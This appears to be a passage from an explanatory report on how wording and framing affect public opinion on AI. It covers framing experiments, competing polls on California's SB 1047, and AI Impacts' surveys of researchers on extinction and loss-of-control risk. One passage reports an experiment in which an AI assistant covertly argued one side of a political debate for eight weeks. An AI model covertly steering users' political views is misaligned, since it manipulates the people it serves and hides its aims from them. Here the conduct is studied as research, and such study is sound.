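The published text gives the same two figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the remaining readers may have been more careful than the control group. Comparing the two articles with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with the control group.

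In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked 2,142 American adults a question involving public money. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, while others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The texts cited either a scientist or a news report, but the choice of source made almost no difference to the results.

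Respondents answered on scales from −100 to 100. Belief that AI is good for the environment was 20.5 points higher among people who read the positive text than in a control group that read nothing, and 29.4 points lower among those who read the negative text. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It was 5.4 points higher after the negative text and 4.2 points lower after the positive one, though the second difference could be due to chance.

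The question about money was whether government should subsidise heating and cooling systems that use AI. Support was 15.4 points higher after the positive text and 6.3 points lower after the negative one. But the positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is the purpose of those systems, so it gave people a reason to support this particular subsidy. The result is weak evidence of whether they would also support government funding for AI research. Some of them may also have learned new facts, rather than just reading familiar ones with a new emphasis.

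The largest of the newer policy experiments was about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or no statement. An optimistic politician promised new jobs and higher productivity, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a third combined both views.

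Among respondents given no statement, 64% said that politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for particular policies didn't follow the same pattern. For example, the pessimistic, optimistic and balanced statements all slightly increased support for redistribution. Support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation rose modestly, by 3.3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.6 points after the balanced one. These measures are closer to research funding than most of the policies in these experiments.

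The next table compares the gaps in answers between people who read the favourable and unfavourable versions. Each gap is a percentage of the full length of the answer scale, except for the yes/no question about intervention, where it is a difference in percentage points. Because the scales differ, small differences between the rows mean little.

| Experiment | Text | Question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
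| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Index of support for AI | 4.5 |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | About 400 words | Developing AI | 15 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | AI's effect on the environment | 25 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 11 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 5 |
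| Battiston and colleagues | Three paragraphs | Whether politicians should intervene | 9 |

In the environmental experiment, the gap was widest when the question was about what people had just read, and narrower when it was about what government should do about it. People's beliefs about AI can therefore change a lot while the policies they support change little.

### When a different description changes little

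Even several pages of text describing AI in human-like terms sometimes make no difference to readers' perceptions of it. Critics of AI coverage often object to words such as "think" and "decide" because they believe these words lead readers to overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 718 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend products and films. Half the packets used human-like language, and the others gave the same information without it.

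Participants answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether it will replace workers, and whether humans could lose control of it, among other subjects. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the assumption of an effect or of none. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no meaningful difference between the two styles on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

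Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about losing control of AI changed, although this topic is close to the subject of the articles.

The researchers compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change in those answers. The question about society stayed the same, so the change in answers to it is more convincing. The results suggest that what a text says about AI matters more than whether it says that AI "thinks".

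The effect of a frame can also depend on the rest of the article. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 Germans read about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Among people whose article described the chatbot in neutral terms, trust in AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the article presented this as progress rather than as a risk. The difference was close to zero when the article stressed either the chatbot's precision or its empathy.

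In their second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that framed AI as either progress or a risk, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The progress article left people less afraid, but the two groups' ratings of the chatbot a few minutes later did not differ detectably. A short conversation with a real chatbot may have affected their ratings more than an article on another use of AI.

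Warnings about different AI dangers also seem to compete for people's concern less than some researchers fear. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe didn't make people less concerned about harms AI already causes, such as bias. But the experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether people would still want to pay for research on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

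### Whether the effects last

Of the experiments that changed people's views on AI policy, only the one on jobs included a follow-up survey. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 respondents again in December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the first survey. They found no remaining difference between the groups on whether politicians should intervene or on any particular policy.

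This is evidence against a strong lasting effect, but a weaker one could have survived. If the follow-up sample was split evenly, each group had about 750 people, and a gap of less than about 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The original gap between readers of the optimistic and pessimistic statements was 9 points, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed, which gave people other political news to think about.

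Experiments on other political issues suggest that persuasion usually fades gradually. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 14% of the chatbots' effect remained in a follow-up with 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

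Those were conversations, in which the persuader could answer objections. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI model. The effect of one sentence about progress is unlikely to last longer than the effect of a conversation.

### From experiments to campaigns

The experiments show that a one-sided text can change the answers people give about AI a few minutes later. In that limited sense, they support the common claim that opinion on AI is easy to sway because most people know little about it. They don't show that a campaign could produce the same change and make it last.

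Experimenters can make people pay attention to a message, whereas someone who sees a political advertisement can scroll past it. Battiston and colleagues didn't let respondents continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of messages for advocates in which people had to keep each message on screen for at least 30 seconds.

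A campaign also has opponents, so people may hear both sides. In the jobs experiment, the balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points compared with no statement, a smaller rise than the pessimistic statement produced. Many people also know both sides already, so repeating a familiar argument gives them little reason to change their minds. In a survey by Brewer and other researchers, Americans brought up both social progress and Pandora's box when they talked about AI in their own words.

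Research on politics in general has found similar results. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found that framing had real but limited effects. *Framing Effects* describes an experiment by Bechtel and colleagues during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who were given an argument moved closer to their own party's position, whichever side the argument favoured. If AI becomes a party issue, earlier framing experiments may not predict well how voters will react.

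Single exposures may understate the effect of campaigns, which repeat their messages for months, but repetition alone is not enough to produce a large effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued one side of the debate on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this had little effect on opinion compared with a single openly persuasive conversation. However, participants may seldom have raised the subject, so their exposure was much weaker than in an advertising campaign.

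Opinion on AI does change outside experiments. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) has surveyed 11 Americans a day through Prolific since April 2024, asking how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the 30 days to the end of May 2026. Jones's analysis suggests that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by nearly one point a year.

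That later decline is about as large as the gap between readers of the two mock news articles, which was 0.91 on a scale of the same length. But the decline happened over a year of real events and news coverage rather than a few minutes of reading, and nobody can say which events or messages caused it. Changes in who uses Prolific could also explain some of it.

Party loyalty may also have affected support. From December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans on average supported AI development more than Democrats did. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful new technology when their own party is in power.

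## Rival polls on California's AI safety bill

Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to test them for dangers and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

While legislators were debating the bill, its supporters and opponents both published polls in which Californians appeared to agree with them. In one survey in early August, 65% of voters supported the bill, compared with 28% in another that began four days after the first ended.

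### What the pollsters told people about the bill

Few people know what a state bill contains, so most respondents probably judged SB 1047 by whatever the pollster told them about it.

The AI Policy Institute, one of the pollsters, campaigns for stricter rules. In *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, it says its core mission is "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. It surveyed 1,000 California voters online on 9 July, and the questionnaire is available as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken "appropriate precautions". They also read that supporters feared cyber attacks and biological weapons, while opponents expected red tape and companies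 leaving the state, with small and open-source developers affected most. In the poll, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

The question included arguments from both sides but favoured supporters. One of the opponents' arguments was that supporters were "fear mongering", which isn't a reason to oppose the bill. The question also didn't mention that the bill would create a new state agency. This may have mattered, because the agency was the least popular of eight provisions when the institute asked about them separately, with 53% in favour, 13% against and 34% unsure, while 74% supported requiring safety measures. A public computing platform for "safe AI research and innovation", another of the provisions, was supported by 54% and opposed by 11%. This is the closest the polls on SB 1047 came to asking about public money for research, and the question didn't mention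 a cost.

Support was also softer than the 59% figure suggests, since only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for the bill and 38% weren't sure. The institute then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or "just right", and 60% chose "just right". That question had no "not sure" option, so even people who didn't know how they wanted their legislators to vote had to judge how strict the bill was.

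In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of another 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 6 points higher than in July, but each poll had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

The poll with the opposite result came from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online for the Chamber from 9 to 12 August (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Before mentioning the bill, the firm told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important.

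Next, respondents read that SB 1047 would create an agency to determine how companies could develop AI. They read that "small startup companies" could be fined tens of millions of dollars if they didn't implement orders from "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave California and take jobs with them. The question didn't mention safety tests, catastrophic harm or any argument for the bill. Of those who read it, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

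The reference to small startups was misleading, since few spend $100 million to train a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says that opponents misrepresented which developers the bill covers, among other points. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber replied that its wording came directly from the bill, while Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

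Wiener's point about the startups was fair, but the bill still included the agency, called the Frontier Model Division, during the Chamber's poll. Wiener removed it on 15 August, three days after the poll ended. However, the division would have overseen compliance with the safety rules, which is a narrower power than deciding how companies develop AI.

Polls for the bill's sponsors were just as one-sided in its favour. For David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), interviewers told 800 likely voters in May that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests revealed a danger such as biological weapons. The interviewers gave no argument against the proposal, and 77% supported it. In September, YouGov showed almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters nationwide in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024),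 a poll for another sponsor, and 78% were in favour and 12% against.

### Differences besides wording

The 37-point gap between the institute's 65% and the Chamber's 28% can't be attributed to wording alone, because the polls differed in other ways. The Chamber polled likely voters who had just been thinking about jobs, while the institute polled California voters more generally. The Chamber also offered "neutral" as an answer where the institute's July question offered "not sure", and someone who leans slightly towards a bill may well call themselves neutral.

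Sampling alone is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Opt-in samples missed by an average of 5.8 points in Pew's comparison, and if both polls had missed by that much in opposite directions, about 25 points would remain. The text people read before answering was therefore probably the main reason. The effects of mentioning jobs, mentioning startups and leaving out the case for the bill can't be separated, because no pollster varied them at random, as researchers do in framing experiments.

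### A poll that an opponent helped to write

After criticism of the earlier polls, Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, agreed on the wording of a new poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The institute's report, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, covers 1,018 likely California voters surveyed online on 13 and 14 September.

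The question described safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Opponents' main argument was now that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt). Supporters again warned of cyber attacks and biological weapons. 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it, which was close to the results of the institute's own polls and far from those of the Chamber's.

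| Poll in 2024 | Case for the bill | Case against | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Prevents catastrophic harm | None | 77 | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute questionnaire, July | Cyber attacks, biological weapons | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small developers | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| Rosenblatt, August | None | Fines for startups, jobs leaving | 28 | 46 | 26 |
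| YouGov, September, national | Prevents catastrophic harm | None | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Cyber attacks, biological weapons | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | 62 | 25 | 13 |

Joint drafting makes it hard for either side to dismiss the result as a trick of wording. It also improved the question, which now mentioned the state board and the lawsuits and included a main objection that Ball actually held. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast recorded after the veto, Ball said it was hard to imagine how the bill could be compatible with open-source versions of much more capable models.

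But Ball was only one opponent, and the question left out the Chamber's worry about companies leaving the state. It also omitted Ball's own complaint that nobody knew what "reasonable care", the bill's legal standard, would mean in practice. Newsom (2024) gave another reason for the veto, that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Both authors accepted the question's wording, but it did not test this objection.

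The margin in the joint poll still depended on which arguments people were given. Supporters led by 37 points on the first question. Their lead was 26 points when Colson and Ball gave more of each side's reasons and asked which side people agreed with more, and 15 points (48% to 33%) when they added prominent names, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it. These were different questions, so the drop doesn't measure persuasion, but the "2.5x" in the institute's headline comes from the question with the widest margin. An agreed paragraph also couldn't make respondents well informed, which is why some researchers brief people at much greater length before asking their opinion.

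### When wording made little difference

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a pause, in a question that mentioned the signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

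To see whether the wording had produced this result, YouGov ran a split-sample experiment with 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. One group read only a simple question about a six-month pause, and 57% supported it (some accounts give 58%). A second group read the original question, with the letter and its warning, and 61% supported the pause. A third group also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened highly beneficial research, and 60% supported the pause. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect.

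With about 330 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Before the experiment, YouGov had also asked all three groups about ways humanity might end, including nuclear war and AI. One more mention of "profound risks" may have had little further effect.

The same question got 69% support on 3 April and 61% a few days later, a bigger difference than any between the three wordings. The letter was fresher news on 3 April, the earlier poll included adults who weren't citizens, and the preceding questions were different. A gap between two polls may therefore have causes other than their wording.

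Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put a more neutral question to 2,444 American adults on Prolific later that April. The question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and mentioned that others disagreed. After adjusting the answers to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% would support a pause, about twice the 25% who would oppose one. It suggests that the neutral wording may explain the lower support, though the different panel and answer options could also have contributed.

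Wording mattered little for the pause but apparently a lot for SB 1047, probably because a six-month pause is easy to understand without help, whereas "SB 1047" means nothing until someone describes it. YouGov varied only the arguments around the pause, while the Chamber changed the proposal itself. The institute's July poll and its joint poll with Ball fit this explanation, since they gave different objections to broadly the same bill and found 59% and 62% support.

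### Choosing between two policies

In a forced-choice question, respondents pick one of two policies, so support for each depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and results of six such questions from the institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters in the US. In the table, "guardrails" means mandatory safety and security measures, and "ban" means a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research shows that it would be safe.

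| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | No regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Guardrails | Ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| Ban | No regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | Local data centres without AI rules | 73 | 6 | 20 |
| No new local data centres | Local data centres without AI rules | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | No new local data centres | 47 | 38 | 15 |

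A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban, and an opponent that 21% did, but neither figure is the level of support for a ban. The first three questions are much more informative together than separately, because they show that voters preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) announced "majority support" for data centres with guardrails. When the only alternative was data centres without AI rules, 73% chose the version with guardrails. When people could also reject new data centres altogether, 47% chose guardrails, short of a majority, and 38% rejected the data centres.

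In these pairings, respondents also read that guardrails would help stop AI from escaping human control or being used to make biological weapons, but they read nothing about expense or delay. They saw no benefit listed for the option of no regulation, such as faster innovation. In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute writes that it paired each option "against its strongest objection", yet the three questions about guardrails, bans and no regulation contain no such objections. Elsewhere in the survey, the institute did include critics' arguments, and large majorities still supported government testing of AI models for national security risks (59%) and compulsory safety tests before release (71%), though both were smaller than 78%.

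Gallup stated a drawback of each option in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. This is better evidence that people would accept some delay in return for safety.

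Gallup's result doesn't show how much delay respondents would accept. "More slowly" is a mild drawback compared with losing jobs or falling behind China, and "as quickly as possible" is an extreme alternative. The word "maintain" also suggests that adequate rules already exist, so someone could choose that option without wanting new ones. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

A popular idea can lose its lead when people are offered a more attractive alternative than simply opposing it. In the institute's June survey, 55% supported working with other countries on shared AI safety standards and 26% opposed it, after reading arguments for and against. A month earlier, a poll described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) had voters choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and having the United States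 act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. The questions and samples were different, but the earlier poll gave people a second policy they could favour for its own sake, rather than only the option to oppose the first.

### How to read a sponsor's poll

Someone who receives a poll from a group with a stake in the result can check a few things before using it.

1. **Read the full question.** The Chamber's result appeared in a Politico newsletter before the Chamber had published the wording, as The American Prospect reported. Until the wording is available, there is no way to know what the percentage means.
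2. **Compare the description with the actual policy.** A fair description is one that an informed opponent of the sponsor would accept, as Ball did.
3. **Look at the answer options.** Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from a question that offered only "sign it" and "reject it". In July, when the AI Policy Institute had asked Californians the same thing with a "not sure" option, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% weren't sure.
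4. **Find out what respondents would have had to give up.** If the answer is nothing, the poll measures whether people like the idea, which is a poor guide to whether they would pay for it.
5. **Look for results that the sponsor would not have wanted.** These deserve extra weight, because the sponsor had no reason to encourage them. Even after reading only arguments against SB 1047, fewer than half of the Chamber's respondents opposed it.

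## Surveys of AI researchers about the risks of AI

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Most voters can't judge how likely that is, so campaigners and governments often cite surveys of AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early example, a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

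### Four groups of experts

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey, and 170 replied. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. One conference was on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the others were on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. The other two groups were the members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

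Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that it would exist one day and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean chance of "extremely bad" (%) |
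|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 8 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18 |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of the replies, and their estimates were two to four times as high as those of the other groups. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give an overall mean of about 12%.

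The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many other sceptics also refused, the results would exaggerate how seriously the field took the subject. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then responded, which is too few to show whether the results were skewed.

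### The 2023 survey

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, was the largest of AI researchers up to that time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the results in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025.

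AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a rule that others can check. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The response rate was 15%. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than people offered nothing, so AI Impacts offered everyone the money. The survey took about 16 minutes.

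Most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short. Split-sample experiments also compared several versions of important questions. A question may therefore have only 655 answers because most respondents were never shown it, not because 2,000 people skipped it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

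Each respondent was asked for one of three probabilities: that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", that humans' inability to control advanced AI systems would cause it, or that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years. All respondents also answered a question almost identical to Müller and Bostrom's, which told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes.

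| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Gave at least 10% (% of respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47 |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51 |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41 |
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5 | 9.0 | 38 |

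In the first row, the mean is more than three times the median because some people gave very high answers, and nobody could answer below zero to balance them. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%, close to the real result. Without the 75% answer, the mean would fall to 9.8% but the median would stay at 5%.

The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean reflects the size of every answer, including extreme ones. Neither measures how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents put the probability at 19% or higher.

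The medians also make the difference between answers to the two questions look larger than it was. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, a difference that could be due to chance alone.

The mean was 16.2% for extinction from AI advances of any kind and 19.4% for extinction from losing control of AI. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, and it is in the wrong direction, because the first category includes the second and so can't be less likely. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. In other experiments, psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

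The fourth question produced a much lower mean. This is also odd, because "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had been told to assume that very capable machines would exist. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, which they may not think about when asked only about extinction. The mean for this question also fell by 5 points in a year, from 14% in 2022, while the means for the first two questions barely changed.

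In all four versions of the question, at least 38% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The exact percentage depended on the wording, but the answers to every version show that many AI researchers took the danger seriously in 2023.

### How the question changes the date

The survey also asked when AI would outperform people at everything, and the wording of this question mattered far more. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey, requiring unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

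One randomly chosen group of respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of such machines to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other group estimated the probability that the machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Either way, each person's answers gave three points on a curve that rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, *F*ᵢ(*t*), to the answers of each person *i*, and then averaged the curves of all *n* people:

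*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*))/*n*.

The forecast is the year in which this average reaches 50%. That year was 17 years away for people who named dates and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction in its earlier surveys. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave a combined forecast of 2047.

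In 2022 the combined forecast had been 2060. Forecasts from the two versions of the question differed by 17 years, more than the 13-year change between surveys. The change still looks real, because both surveys combined the same two versions. But anyone comparing dates from this survey and a different one needs to know which question each survey used.

The second test compared tasks with occupations. Some respondents forecast the date of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

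This comparison is less well controlled than the first. Respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for all occupations. This may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may have thought of physical work only when they were asked about occupations, or may have been predicting when employers would use the machines, though the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

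These differences matter for research policy. Taken alone, the answers about occupations would suggest that there were 93 years left to prepare, while those of people who named dates for tasks would suggest 17.

### Support for safety research

Unlike the American polls on AI funding, the AI Impacts survey asked about safety research separately. It defined this as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and asked how much more or less society should prioritise it than it does now.

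In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 AI researchers who were asked wanted AI safety research to have more or much more priority. The share was 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. The question gave examples of safety research, ranging from making AI systems easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. Half of the 2023 group saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to their answers.

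This is good evidence that most respondents favoured more safety research, but weak evidence about budgets, because the question didn't mention money or what society would have to give up. Some respondents may also have hoped to benefit from new grants. The question was about a change from the current level, so the rise since 2016 shows that more researchers wanted an increase, but not how much safety research they wanted in total.

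Respondents were less enthusiastic when asked about a more specific problem. Some read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an advanced AI may do exactly what people tell it to, even when that isn't what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems, so a funder couldn't use the 70% figure to justify a programme on Russell's problem in particular.

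Despite their support for safety research, researchers were divided on how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are best read as opinion from the year after ChatGPT's release, before most of the progress that has since changed the field.

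### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The most common criticism of the survey is that 85% of the people invited didn't take part. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to answer, the results would be too pessimistic. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

One of her replies is that 15% is a normal response rate for such a survey. An analysis of 199 online surveys suggests a rate of about 10% for an invitation list of this size, and a similar survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. This answers the charge that AI Impacts did an unusually poor job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

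Her evidence about who knew what the survey covered is more useful. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. So people didn't leave in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction.

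Some researchers may still have recognised the organisers' names or followed links to earlier surveys. So the strongest evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, because they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI. AI Impacts reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot.

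This makes it hard to argue that a group of committed activists produced the median. The mean is easier to question because it depends on the people who gave the highest answers. If they were more likely to take part, the mean would be too high even if the median was right.

The researchers also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia also responded less often. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median risk estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. A more representative sample might therefore have produced higher estimates of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions another possible bias, that such surveys may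 attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Checks of this kind cannot prove that the other 85% would have answered the same way, but an independent survey offers some further evidence. Grace and colleagues report that in 2019 a different team surveyed researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. Asked a very similar question about long-run impact, they gave a median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys with published results. The difference may be partly due to chance or the habit of giving round numbers, but it suggests that the true median could be somewhat lower than 5%. It does not suggest that researchers generally dismissed the danger.

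### Leading questions and doubtful forecasts

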